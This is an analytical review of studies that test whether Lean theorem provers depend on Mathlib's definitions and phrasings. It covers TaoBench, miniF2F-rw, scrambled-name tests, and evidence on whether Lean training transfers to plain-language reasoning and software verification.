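Most provers train on statements that use Mathlib's definitions, and most benchmarks test them on similar statements. A high score could therefore mean that a prover is good at mathematical reasoning in general, or that it has learned which lemmas and tactics usually work on familiar kinds of statement. The difference matters to anyone who needs new definitions, as research mathematicians often do.

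Researchers try to separate these explanations with paired tests, in which they write each problem as two formal statements with the same meaning and compare how often a prover succeeds on each. In the LeanDojo tests, ReProver scored lower on theorems with unseen premises, but this result was harder to interpret because the two test sets contained different theorems. Gui and colleagues reworded the plain-language input, so they tested translation into Lean, whereas the tests below start from Lean statements.

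### TaoBench

Terence Tao's Lean companion to his textbook *Analysis I* builds many basic objects, such as numbers and sets, from scratch, although some chapters combine his definitions with Mathlib's. *TAOBENCH* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes 150 exercises from the companion and states each one twice, once with Tao's definitions and once with Mathlib's.

One exercise is about backwards induction. Suppose that P(m + 1) always implies P(m), and that P(n) is true. Then P(m) is true for every m up to n. With Tao's definitions, slightly shortened and with some names changed, the exercise looks like this:

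```lean
namespace Chapter2

inductive Nat where
  | zero : Nat
  | succ : Nat → Nat

postfix:100 "++" => Chapter2.Nat.succ

abbrev Nat.recurse (f : Nat → Nat → Nat) (c : Nat) : Nat → Nat :=
  fun n ↦ match n with
  | Nat.zero => c
  | Nat.succ n => f n (recurse f c n)

abbrev Nat.add (n m : Nat) : Nat := Nat.recurse (fun _ sum ↦ sum++) m n

instance : Add Nat where add := Nat.add
instance : LE Nat where le x y := ∃ a : Nat, y = x + a

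theorem Nat.backwards_induction {P : Nat → Prop} {n : Nat}
    (step : ∀ m, P (m++) → P m) (start : P n) :
    ∀ m ≤ n, P m := by sorry

end Chapter2
```

Here a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number, and `m++` means the successor of m. The code then defines addition and the relation ≤. The Mathlib version needs only the theorem, because Lean and Mathlib already supply the rest:

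```lean
theorem Nat.backwards_induction {P : ℕ → Prop} {n : ℕ}
    (step : ∀ m, P (m + 1) → P m) (start : P n) :
    ∀ m ≤ n, P m := by sorry
```

To make the Tao versions, a program listed the definitions each exercise depends on, and an AI agent copied them from Tao's files until the result compiled. GPT-5.1 then wrote the Mathlib versions, looking up Mathlib's conventions on the web, and checked whether each pair had the same meaning. These checks failed 154 times, about twice as often as compilation did. Human reviewers judged 108 pairs fully equivalent and 31 nearly equivalent, and corrected the other 11. The 31 differ because Tao's definitions don't always match Mathlib's exactly.

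The specialised provers had 128 attempts per problem and the general-purpose models had 8.

| Model | Attempts | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B, without reasoning | 128 | 38.0% | 54.7% | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B | 128 | 41.3% | 69.3% | 28.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 8B | 128 | 37.3% | 70.7% | 33.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 32B | 128 | 49.3% | 72.7% | 23.3 |
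| Kimina-Prover 8B | 128 | 22.0% | 50.0% | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 52.0% | 64.7% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 46.0% | 60.7% | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 47.3% | 70.0% | 22.7 |

The specialised provers lost about 26 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 solved more of the Tao versions than any of them, with a sixteenth as many attempts, although three of them did better on the Mathlib versions. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the provers struggle with unfamiliar definitions rather than with the mathematics, and that general-purpose models are better at using definitions given in the prompt.

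### Why the provers lose points on Tao's versions

The gap between the two versions is much larger for problems that need many definitions. For the 35 problems that need none of Tao's definitions, the average score was about the same in both versions, 67.1% and 68.1%. For the 34 problems that need at least ten, it was 6.4% with Tao's definitions and 53.4% with Mathlib's. This is consistent with unfamiliar definitions confusing the provers, but problems with many definitions also have longer prompts and usually fewer lemmas the prover can use.

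The backwards induction exercise shows how much missing lemmas can matter. If m ≤ n, then n = m + a for some a, and we can prove P(m) by induction on a. The proof needs two facts, m + 0 = m and m + (a + 1) = (m + a) + 1. Both are true by definition for Lean's natural numbers, because Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number. Tao uses recursion on the first number, so each fact needs its own proof by induction. Tao's book proves both before this exercise, but the benchmark omits them. Tactics for Lean's natural numbers, such as `omega`, also don't work on Tao's.

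Goedel-Prover-V2 32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and the Tao version in none. The two statements mean the same thing, but Tao's takes more work to prove. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they included only the definitions needed to state each exercise, and that a proof often needs material from outside the prompt. Their test therefore can't separate trouble with new definitions from the extra work of proving missing lemmas. Adding the earlier lemmas from Tao's book to each prompt would help separate them.

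Most of the loss also comes from one chapter, on set theory, which contains 64 of the 150 problems and accounts for 83% of the specialised provers' combined loss. Tao develops set theory from separate axioms, so Mathlib's many lemmas about sets don't apply. On the other 86 problems, the average loss was about 8 points. In the chapters on real numbers and continuous functions, the specialised provers did slightly better with Tao's definitions.

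Some of Tao's definitions may be easier to work with than Mathlib's. One exercise is the squeeze theorem, which says that if f ≤ g ≤ h and both f and h converge to L, then so does g. Tao uses the textbook ε and δ definition of convergence, while Mathlib uses filters, which are more abstract and cover every kind of limit. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved the Tao version in 2 of 128 attempts and the Mathlib version in none. Taylor and colleagues take this as a sign that the explicit definition suits the model better, but two successes are too few to tell. If both versions were equally hard, there would still be a one in two chance that both successes came from the same version.

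When Taylor and colleagues removed Tao's definitions from the prompt, every specialised prover did worse, by between 2 and 19 points. Long prompts are therefore probably not the main problem, and the result counts against the researchers' suggestion that definitions in the prompt can be harmful. The comparison is imperfect because some of the proofs written without the definitions used Mathlib's objects to avoid the hard part of the exercise. Long proofs may be more of a problem, since the specialised provers could write at most 8,192 tokens of reasoning.

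The number of attempts also affects the size of the gap. For example, a prover might prove the Mathlib version of every problem in half of its attempts and the Tao version in one of every 100.

| Attempts | Mathlib version | Tao version | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 49 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 7.7% | 92 |
| 128 | over 99.9% | 72.4% | 28 |

Even with the same prover in every row, the gap varies with the number of attempts, and it is largest with 8. In TaoBench, the general-purpose models had fewer attempts than the specialised provers, so their smaller losses don't prove that they are less sensitive to definitions. GPT-5.1's score on the Tao versions is stronger evidence of lower sensitivity, because it was the highest even though the model had fewer attempts.

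### The Natural Number Game with scrambled names

The Natural Number Game is an online Lean tutorial in which players prove facts about natural numbers from basic axioms using a small set of tactics. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) tested five models on the game's 68 problems after replacing the names of definitions, operators, axioms and theorems with random strings. For example, `add_comm`, the theorem that `a + b = b + a`, might become `Zq7k`, the theorem that `Uxm a b = Uxm b a`.

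A noise level λ between 0 and 1 controlled how much of each name changed. The chance of replacing a character was λ^2.5, so λ = 0.4 replaced about 10% of the characters and λ = 1 replaced all of them. The program also inserted and deleted some characters. Li tested each model at six noise levels, with five attempts per problem at each level and no feedback from Lean.

Each prompt contained the definitions, the allowed tactics and the theorems from earlier in the game, so the models had the kind of lemmas that TaoBench leaves out. They had to work without Mathlib whether or not the names were familiar.

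Li then used a statistical test to see whether accuracy varied with the noise level. The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the noise had no effect.

| Model | Li's category | p-value for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 0.0001 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.024 |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 0.086 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.157 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Specialised, with reasoning | 0.308 |

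Accuracy fell significantly for the two general models but not for the three that reason at length before answering. Li concludes that the general models had relied partly on the meaning of the names. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that the names made no difference, especially with only five runs, and GPT-5's result was close to that threshold. The paper shows the accuracy scores only in a chart, so the size of the drops is hard to judge.

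All five models also took significantly longer to answer when the names were unfamiliar. Li attributes this to a more intensive search for a proof. Random strings usually take more tokens to write than ordinary words, which may explain part of the delay.

The scrambled problems still have the structure of ordinary arithmetic, which a model could recognize. Li found no answer that mentioned the original names or the axioms' usual source, but a model could use the resemblance without mentioning it. A harder test would use axioms that don't describe any familiar subject.

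DeepSeek-Prover-V2's steady accuracy suggests that strange names don't explain most of its 28-point loss on TaoBench. The missing lemmas are a more likely cause. But the comparison isn't exact, because Li used an online service that may have run the large version of the model, while Taylor and colleagues tested the small one.

### Equivalent versions of MiniF2F problems

Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, kept Mathlib's definitions and changed only how each statement is written. Their benchmark, miniF2F-rw, has 5,726 rewritten versions of the 488 MiniF2F problems. This is one of the originals:

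```lean
theorem mathd_algebra_405 (S : Finset ℕ)
    (h : ∀ x, x ∈ S ↔ 0 < x ∧ x ^ 2 + 4 * x + 4 < 20) :
    S.card = 2 := by sorry
```

It says that exactly two positive whole numbers satisfy x² + 4x + 4 < 20. A rewritten version factors the expression and swaps the sides of the conclusion:

```lean
theorem mathd_algebra_405_v2 (S : Finset ℕ)
    (h : ∀ x, x ∈ S ↔ 0 < x ∧ (x + 2) ^ 2 < 20) :
    2 = S.card := by sorry
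```

GPT-5.4 wrote 5 to 15 versions of each problem. For a fifth of these versions, it wrote another with the variables and hypotheses renamed. Olejniczak and colleagues removed needlessly complicated versions, such as those that wrote 1 as 0!, and versions that did part of the prover's work. They also required a Lean proof that each version and the original imply each other. In the example, one direction of this proof shows that the original hypothesis implies the rewritten one, and that 2 = |S| implies |S| = 2. This is a stronger check than TaoBench's, which relied on a language model and human reviewers.

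The table compares eight attempts at the original with eight attempts at one randomly chosen rewriting. MiniF2F is split into validation and test halves, and developers often use the validation half to choose between versions of a model.

| Prover | Validation, original | Validation, rewritten | Test, original | Test, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7% | 51.6% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
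| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 58.6% | 53.9% | 52.9% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B, without reasoning | 78.4% | 71.1% | 61.7% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B | 78.1% | 75.9% | 71.0% | 68.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 8B | 81.1% | 79.5% | 74.6% | 72.9% |
| Kimina-Prover 8B | 73.4% | 70.9% | 68.2% | 66.5% |

Every prover did worse on the rewritten problems. The first three, which don't reason before writing a proof, lost 2.0 to 7.3 points, and the three reasoning provers lost 1.6 to 2.5. More attempts reduced the effect of the wording. The reasoning provers lost 2.8 to 4.7 points with a single attempt and 0.6 to 2.0 with 32.

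DeepSeek-Prover-V2 without reasoning lost 7.3 points on the validation half but only 2.0 on the test half. Its developers had used the validation problems to select the model, and Olejniczak and colleagues take the larger drop as a sign that it depends on how those problems are stated. If so, part of its validation score comes from familiarity with them.

The effects on individual problems can be much larger than these averages. In some cases DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at an original statement but proved a rewritten version in 8 or even all 16 of its attempts. When a prover fails on a theorem, it may therefore be worth restating the theorem and trying again.

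### Symmetry, and a way to use it

Olejniczak and colleagues use the term success invariance for the ideal behaviour, in which a prover is equally likely to prove the statements T and T′ in one attempt whenever Lean's tactics can turn each into the other. Both directions matter because a tactic can discard information. For example, it can replace the fact that x > 1 with the weaker fact that x > 0, which does not imply the original. For this reason, the researchers describe rewritings with category theory, which allows irreversible steps, instead of with groups, the usual mathematical tool for symmetry.

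Some changes in wording don't affect provers that choose one tactic at a time. These provers receive only the proof state, so they are equally likely to prove two statements that lead to the same initial state. But a statement written with x² + 4x + 4 leads to a different state from one written with (x + 2)², so they could still do better on one than the other.

A simple remedy is to divide the attempts among several versions of the theorem. Suppose a prover never proves one version but proves another in half of its attempts. Eight attempts at a version chosen at random have about a 50% chance of producing a proof, while four attempts at each version have about a 94% chance.

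Olejniczak and colleagues built a program that does this for new theorems. It rewrites a theorem's statement using lemmas from a set of more than 30,000 in Mathlib, each of which replaces an expression with an equal or equivalent one without extra conditions. It then picks the seven versions to which the prover's language model assigns the highest average probability per token, and divides the proof attempts among these and the original. Lean makes each rewrite with known tactics, so the program can turn a proof of any version into a proof of the original.

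The effect varied by model. With 32 attempts on the test half of MiniF2F, Kimina-Prover's score rose from 71.3% to 74.4%. With 64 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 without reasoning gained less than a point, and Goedel-Prover-DPO fell from 59.0% to 57.1%. The method needs no further training.

Dividing the attempts helped more on *Ineq-Comp* (2025), a benchmark of inequalities and simple variations on them. With 64 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 without reasoning proved 66.7% of the original inequalities but only 37.3% of the variations. Dividing the attempts raised the second figure to 45.5%. The variations share a proof idea with the originals but aren't strictly equivalent to them, so some may be harder. Training on more variations helped only with the inequalities those variations came from.

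*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) reports another test, in which experts reformulated 30 university-level problems. One original problem was to prove that a certain triangle consists of all weighted averages of its three corners, and its reformulation was to prove that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing those corners. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved only the original in six pairs and only the reformulation in none. For GPT-5.4, the numbers were two and one. Most of the 14 models did better on the originals, but the counts are small, and the reformulations may need extra steps. In the triangle example, a prover also has to relate the smallest convex set to the weighted averages or find another argument.

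### How far provers depend on Mathlib

There seem to be no published reruns of these paired tests on the strongest models of late 2026. The newest general-purpose models tested in TaoBench are about a year old, and the provers tested in miniF2F-rw date from 2025. *TaoAnalysisBench*, a larger dataset based on the same textbook, has three versions of each of its 593 problems and would suit a rerun.

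Current models are far stronger on ordinary benchmarks than earlier ones, and several have perfect scores on Vals AI's ProofBench. But ProofBench has only one version of each problem and lets models search Mathlib, so a perfect score doesn't show how much a model depends on Mathlib.

Two other projects show that agents can work with definitions that Mathlib lacks. The LAMP agent proved nearly all of its test theorems on a subject missing from Mathlib, where specialised provers mostly failed. Urban's agent formalised topology in a proof assistant that doesn't have Mathlib. Neither project included a matching set of problems with Mathlib's definitions, so the results don't show how much time or how many failed attempts the unfamiliar definitions added.

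*AutoformBench* (2026) has 341 tasks from 24 advanced mathematical sources. An agent receives a formal statement and an ordinary-language proof, and has to write the Lean proof along with any definitions and lemmas it needs. The developers found that recent models' success depended less on the branch of mathematics than on whether they could build the missing definitions and lemmas.

The paired tests therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one Taylor and colleagues draw. The specialised provers of 2025 depended heavily on Mathlib's lemmas and the tactics that work with its definitions, and somewhat on statements having a familiar form. Unfamiliar names slowed every model Li tested, but had no clear effect on the accuracy of those that reason at length. It is still unknown how much trouble new definitions cause by themselves, because no test has changed the definitions while giving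 provers equally useful lemmas in both versions.

A prover's score on Mathlib-based problems is a poor guide to how well it will do on a project with its own definitions. Someone choosing a prover would learn more by testing it on a few theorems from the project, with access to the lemmas already proved there and the same tools and budget it will have in real use.

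## What Lean results show about reasoning outside Lean

The question of whether Lean training improves reasoning in general is too vague to test, but it can be split into at least four narrower questions. To test any of them, researchers need to train two copies of the same base model with the same amount of compute, one on Lean and the other, as a control, on something else.

| Skill | What to do after training |
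|---|---|
| Plain-language mathematics | Give both models new problems to solve in ordinary language |
| Verifying software | Have both prove programs correct, if the Lean training covered only mathematics |
| Fields without a checker | Have experts compare the models' arguments, for example in law, without knowing which model wrote which |
| Choosing what to prove | Have mathematicians rate the models' conjectures in the same way |

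Few published experiments come close to this design, and most of those concern mathematics.

### Plain-language mathematics after Lean training

Some evidence comes from MathAdv, the university-level benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, which has questions in ordinary language as well as Lean theorems. In one Lean problem, the model has to prove a formula for the average time a random walk takes to reach one of two limits. In the direct-answer version, it has to find the formula, and in the multiple-choice version, it picks the most useful theorem from a list of five.

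| Model | Lean proofs | Direct answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base model | 1.3% | 25.9% | 53.1% |
| The same after fine-tuning | 9.1% | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 11.3% | 37.0% | 33.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 10.6% | 4.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 64.2% | 82.9% |

As DeepSeek's prover trained on Lean, it got better at calculating answers and worse at recognizing the relevant theorem. The direct-answer percentages are consistent with a set of 81 problems, so the improvement from 25.9% to 37.0% is nine problems. The final model scored five points higher, 42.0%, when Yuan and colleagues paired it with a tree search for Lean proofs. It is not obvious how such a search would help with a plain-language answer, so differences of five points may not mean much.

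Goedel-Prover-SFT started from the same base model and ended with a similar Lean score, but it could answer almost none of the direct questions and did about as well as guessing on the multiple-choice ones. The training data may explain the difference. Yu, Peng and colleagues note in *FormalMATH* (2025) that DeepSeek's developers had trained their prover to write ordinary-language reasoning alongside its Lean code. Goedel-Prover-SFT may simply have become unlikely to answer in anything but Lean.

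GPT-5.4 and Goedel-Prover-SFT have the same Lean score, yet one answers 13 times as many direct questions as the other. A Lean score alone is therefore weak evidence of how well a model does mathematics in plain language. The table can't isolate the effect of Lean training, because nobody trained another copy of the base model for the same time on something else.

Even within Lean, transfer is uneven. *PhysProver* (2026) trained a prover on physics problems in Lean and tested it on MiniF2F with 16 attempts per problem. Its overall score stayed about the same or rose slightly, but it did worse on problems from the AIME, a hard school competition.

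### Mixing formal and plain-language reasoning

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Reason Formally*, used a Lean prover to answer ordinary mathematics questions. One question asks for the smallest positive number C such that a certain matrix never stretches a vector by more than a factor of C. Their system handles it as follows:

1. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, turns the question into a claim to prove, namely that a smallest such C exists. This avoids having to guess the answer before translating the problem.
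2. Another model translates the claim into Lean.
3. A 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover receives both the question and the Lean statement. It usually works out the question in ordinary language first.
4. Qwen3-8B finds the answer, 4, in the prover's reasoning.

The table gives the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. MATH-500 has 500 school-level problems, and the AMC set has 83 from a school competition.

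| System | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Full system, with Qwen3-8B in place of the prover | 88.3% | 80.7% |
| Full system, with Kimina-Prover | 89.8% | 84.3% |

About two thirds of the gain on MATH-500 remained without the Lean-trained prover, Kimina-Prover. The prover added about seven problems on MATH-500 and three on the AMC set. Even this smaller gain may have little to do with Lean, because two different models usually solve more problems between them than one model does with the same number of attempts. Replacing Kimina-Prover with a general-purpose model of similar size would have been a better control.

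The 8,192-token limit may also have mattered. On the 30 problems that only the full system had solved, Qwen3-8B still failed in 64 attempts, usually because it kept re-examining its work and never gave an answer. A higher limit might have helped it finish.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the system never uses the result of Lean's check. Its score is therefore less useful than pass@16 in Lean, because the user isn't told which of the 16 answers is right.

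One example shows that Lean training need not destroy a model's ability to reason in plain language. Kimina-Prover was given a question about whether 4x³ − 7y³ = 2003 has integer solutions, together with an unrelated Lean theorem about a volume. It correctly showed that the equation has none, because 4x³ would have to leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, which is impossible. It then proved the theorem.

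*FANS* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2025) does use Lean's verdict. It translates a model's candidate answers into Lean claims, tries to prove them, and favours those with accepted proofs. With a DeepSeek mathematics model, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 62.6% to 63.8%, or six problems. The largest improvement reported for the stronger baselines, a relative gain of 8.33%, is one extra problem out of 40. The system can help a user choose an answer, but it doesn't make the model better at mathematics.

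### Lean's verdicts as labels for ordinary proofs

The best-controlled evidence is about judging proofs rather than writing them. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find errors in ordinary-language proofs, using Lean to produce the training labels.

A Claude model wrote each proof as numbered steps, pairing every sentence with a piece of Lean code, and never saw Lean's response. Steps before the first Lean error counted as correct, and the failing step and everything after it as incorrect. A second model call removed proofs that had failed only because of how the Lean code was written, which left 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps.

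Qwen3-4B then learned by reinforcement learning to label the steps, without seeing any Lean code. For a proof with an error, the reward is

0.7 × (share of correct steps it marks correct) × (share of incorrect steps it marks incorrect) + 0.3 if its overall verdict is right

If steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are wrong and the model flags only step 6, it scores 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. A model that marks every step as correct scores zero because the formula multiplies the two shares.

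For comparison, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two more copies of Qwen3-4B for the same number of updates. One learned from PRM800K, a set of human labels on solutions to problems with short answers, and the other from solving problems. Each column below uses a different measure, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Training | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
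|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 42.5 | 74.3 |
| Solving problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 52.4 | 41.5 | 71.2 |
| Human labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 43.3 | 83.0 |
| Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 47.4 | 74.9 |

Training on Lean's labels gave the best result in four of the five tests. Training on human labels worked better on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. The first test came from the same process as the training data, so the other four are better evidence.

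The labels still have errors. When another model, Claude Opus 5, reviewed 60 rejected steps from the two most common kinds of mathematical error, it judged 26 of them sound. No version was trained on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so part of the gain may come from training on full proofs rather than from Lean. The practical benefit is also modest so far. When choosing among 16 proofs of an olympiad-level problem, the trained model picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

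In this experiment, Lean's verdicts on the steps transferred, not any skill at writing Lean. Requiring a model to write Lean can make its reasoning worse. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), a model earned a reward only if it followed its plain-language reasoning on logic puzzles with a complete Lean proof. It earned the reward in only 13.8% of cases on one set of puzzles and 4.4% on a harder set. Most of the accepted proofs were a single automatic tactic, which revealed little about whether the reasoning was sound. The model ended up less accurate and reasoned less soundly than one rewarded only for correct answers.

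### Verifying software

Lean uses the same language for programs and proofs, so skill at proving theorems could plausibly carry over to proving software correct. In the March 2026 talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) described how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved a theorem about it. With shorter names, the theorem is:

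```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

The theorem guarantees that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any file under a gigabyte. No amount of testing could provide this useful guarantee. But a program that "compresses" a file by leaving it unchanged would satisfy the same theorem, so the test suite still matters. The theorem also covers only the new Lean version, not the C code that people use.

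In another of de Moura's examples, ten AI agents built a small programming language in a weekend, with 52 theorems about it and roughly 7,400 lines of Lean. He concludes that AI ability is no longer what limits software verification.

These examples can't show transfer from mathematical theorem proving, because the model in the zlib example had no such training. They suggest that general programming and reasoning ability was enough. No published test seems to have shown that training a model in Lean on mathematics alone makes it better at verifying software than a control.

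### Fields without a checker

In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested transfer to subjects other than mathematics. They used Isabelle and the automated solver Z3, not Lean, to label 40,000 reasoning steps in formal logic and arithmetic problems. They trained two small models on the labels and had each choose the best of seven ordinary-language solutions.

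The average score on mathematics rose from 53.0% to 54.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 64.8% to 66.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Kamoi and colleagues also report gains on tasks unlike the training data, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the trained models with the same models without further training, so any practice at judging steps might have produced some of the gain.

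Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, had a model check its reasoning with solvers and short programs as it went along. In one example, Alice scored higher than Bob and Charlie, and Diana scored higher than Charlie. A model reasoning in ordinary language concluded that Diana scored higher than Bob, which doesn't follow, and the formal check exposed the mistake.

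They compared this model with one fine-tuned only on ordinary-language reasoning, using 500 questions from each area.

| Area | Correct, ordinary language only | Correct, with formal checks |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 219 | 291 |
| Mathematics | 163 | 243 |
| General | 166 | 213 |

The gains are large, but the model could use the tools during the test. The results therefore show that having a checker helps, not that training with one improves reasoning without it.

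Both projects also used questions with known answers. Neither tested whether a model writes better arguments in subjects such as history, where experts may disagree about what follows from the evidence. In an October interview, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), de Moura discussed finance, chemistry, accounting and law as further areas for formal methods. To use Lean in such a field, someone first has to write the field's rules as formal definitions. Lean could then check some answers in that field, but this would not show that Lean training helps a model reason without a checker.

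### Choosing what to prove

A reward based on whether Lean accepts a proof can't teach a model which theorems are worth proving, because Lean accepts any correct proof, whether it shows that 7,431 is odd or settles a famous conjecture. Self-play Theorem Prover generates its own training problems, favoring conjectures that it can nearly prove. These are good exercises, but not necessarily interesting mathematics.

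*LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) treats deciding which conjectures are worth formalizing as a separate problem from proving them. The survey *From Solvers to Research* lists generating conjectures and concepts among five priorities for future work. Terence Tao, one of its senior authors, said in an interview quoted by de Moura that judging whether a conjecture is plausible still depends on "human experts and the test of time".

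No experiment seems to have compared the conjectures of a Lean-trained model with those of a control model. Such an experiment would be hard to run, partly because mathematicians may take years to find out whether a conjecture was fruitful. Researchers could get a faster but less reliable answer from blind ratings of the conjectures.

### Plain-language solutions as hints

If Lean provers reason much as people do in ordinary language, giving them an ordinary-language solution should help. Yu and colleagues tested this on 425 problems from FormalMATH with two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, allowing 3,200 attempts per problem. In the first setting, the prover wrote only Lean code. In the second, it also wrote its own reasoning, and in the third, it received an ordinary-language solution as well.

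| Prover | Lean code only | With its own reasoning | With a written solution too |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 47.0% | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 49.8% | 51.7% | 51.2% |

The provers did slightly worse when given a solution in ordinary language than when they used only their own reasoning, by about six problems in one case and two in the other. They still did better than when they wrote only code. Yu and colleagues suggest that such solutions skip details that Lean's tactics need.

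Their main example doesn't support this explanation. The task is to prove that x³ + y⁴ = 7 has no integer solutions. The prover succeeded with its own reasoning, using remainders after division by 13. Given the written solution, it tried remainders after division by 7 and failed. The second argument is wrong, although Yu and colleagues describe it as correct in outline. It includes the false claim that y⁴ can only leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 2, when 3⁴ = 81 leaves 4. More importantly, if x and y are both multiples of 7, then x³ + y⁴ leaves the same remainder as 7, so there is no contradiction and adding detail to the solution could not have made it a valid Lean proof.

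Yuan and colleagues gave models a hint naming the theorem or method that a multiple-choice question was about. The hint helped two general-purpose DeepSeek models but substantially lowered the scores of two Goedel provers. Informal proofs also helped Claude Opus 4.7 in the Live Lean Triathlon tests.

The FormalMATH result therefore seems to apply to the small specialised provers of the time rather than to formal proof in general. A model trained mostly on one kind of prompt can easily do worse when the prompt changes.

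### General-purpose models that became strong in Lean

Transfer in the other direction, from general ability to Lean, is much easier to see. In March 2025, four general-purpose models had solved none of PutnamBench's 657 problems with one attempt each. By December, *The Three Horsemen* (Patel, 2025) reported 213 proofs from an ordinary coding agent. The prompt told the agent to replace the `sorry` in a file with a valid proof, compile the file to check it, and add no axioms. Patel wrote that this result would have taken third place on the leaderboard. Patel also wrote that Lean-specific tools and an AI-written proof given as a hint made "very little difference", but gave no figures.

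The contrast between a single attempt and an agent also appears in MathAdv. GPT-5.4 without tools proved 10.6% of the theorems, while Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 21.9%. With OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which can search Mathlib and read error messages, GPT-5.4 proved 21 theorems that it had failed to prove without tools.

Most of the agents' proofs were short, and only seven of the Codex proofs built a chain of three or more intermediate results. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly helped when the model already had the mathematical idea and needed to express it in Lean. This fits GPT-5.4's much higher score on the plain-language questions.

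By autumn 2026, three Claude models had solved all of ProofBench's private problems. Developers rarely disclose their training data, and a general-purpose model may have trained on a great deal of Lean, including through reinforcement learning with Lean checking its proofs. The result therefore doesn't establish that general reasoning plus a compiler is enough. To measure how much Lean training matters, someone would have to train a model on almost no Lean and then give it the same tools. Urban's topology project came close to this test, since its agent worked in a proof assistant for which little code existed.

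### Lean and ordinary language at the Mathematical Olympiad

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, equivalent to a silver medal. AlphaProof worked in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 used a special language for geometry. Experts had translated the problems for them, and AlphaProof needed days for some of its proofs.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each scored 35 points, enough for gold, by writing proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. De Moura's talk lists gold for Harmonic's Aristotle and silver for ByteDance's Seed-Prover, both of which wrote their proofs in Lean.

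| Year | System | Language of the proofs | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Lean and a geometry language | Silver |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | Ordinary language | Gold |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | Ordinary language | Gold |
| 2025 | Aristotle | Lean | Gold |
| 2025 | Seed-Prover | Lean | Silver |

De Moura points out that every AI system that solved Olympiad problems with formal proofs used Lean. This is a good argument for choosing Lean over other proof assistants, but it doesn't show that formal proof is the better way to solve the problems. Google's change of method suggests that formal proof was not necessary for Olympiad problems by 2025.

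The formal systems' advantage was that Lean could check their proofs once someone had confirmed that the problems were stated correctly, while people had to read and grade the ordinary-language proofs. The medals also don't show whether Lean training contributed to the two ordinary-language systems, because their developers haven't published what they trained on.

### Lean's role in the discoveries of 2026

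When an AI system produces a new theorem with a Lean proof, Lean may have guided the search by rejecting bad steps, or it may only have checked an argument the system had already found. Only the first case would show that formal feedback helped the discovery.

The public evidence on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result mainly suggests that agents used Lean to check the proof. OpenAI released both a written proof and a Lean proof, and Bastounis and colleagues found that the two use different estimates in at least two places, as one would expect if agents had started from a written argument and changed it where a different argument was easier to formalize in Lean. The evidence doesn't rule out that agents also tried partial arguments in Lean while searching for the proof.

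Most of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came without Lean code, which suggests that OpenAI's system could produce and write up research arguments without first having a full Lean proof. Many of those arguments still need checking, and Lean would be most useful for that.

Lean also helped check the results on the Jacobian conjecture, the Hopf problem and the Riemann hypothesis, but this checking doesn't show how the systems found the arguments.

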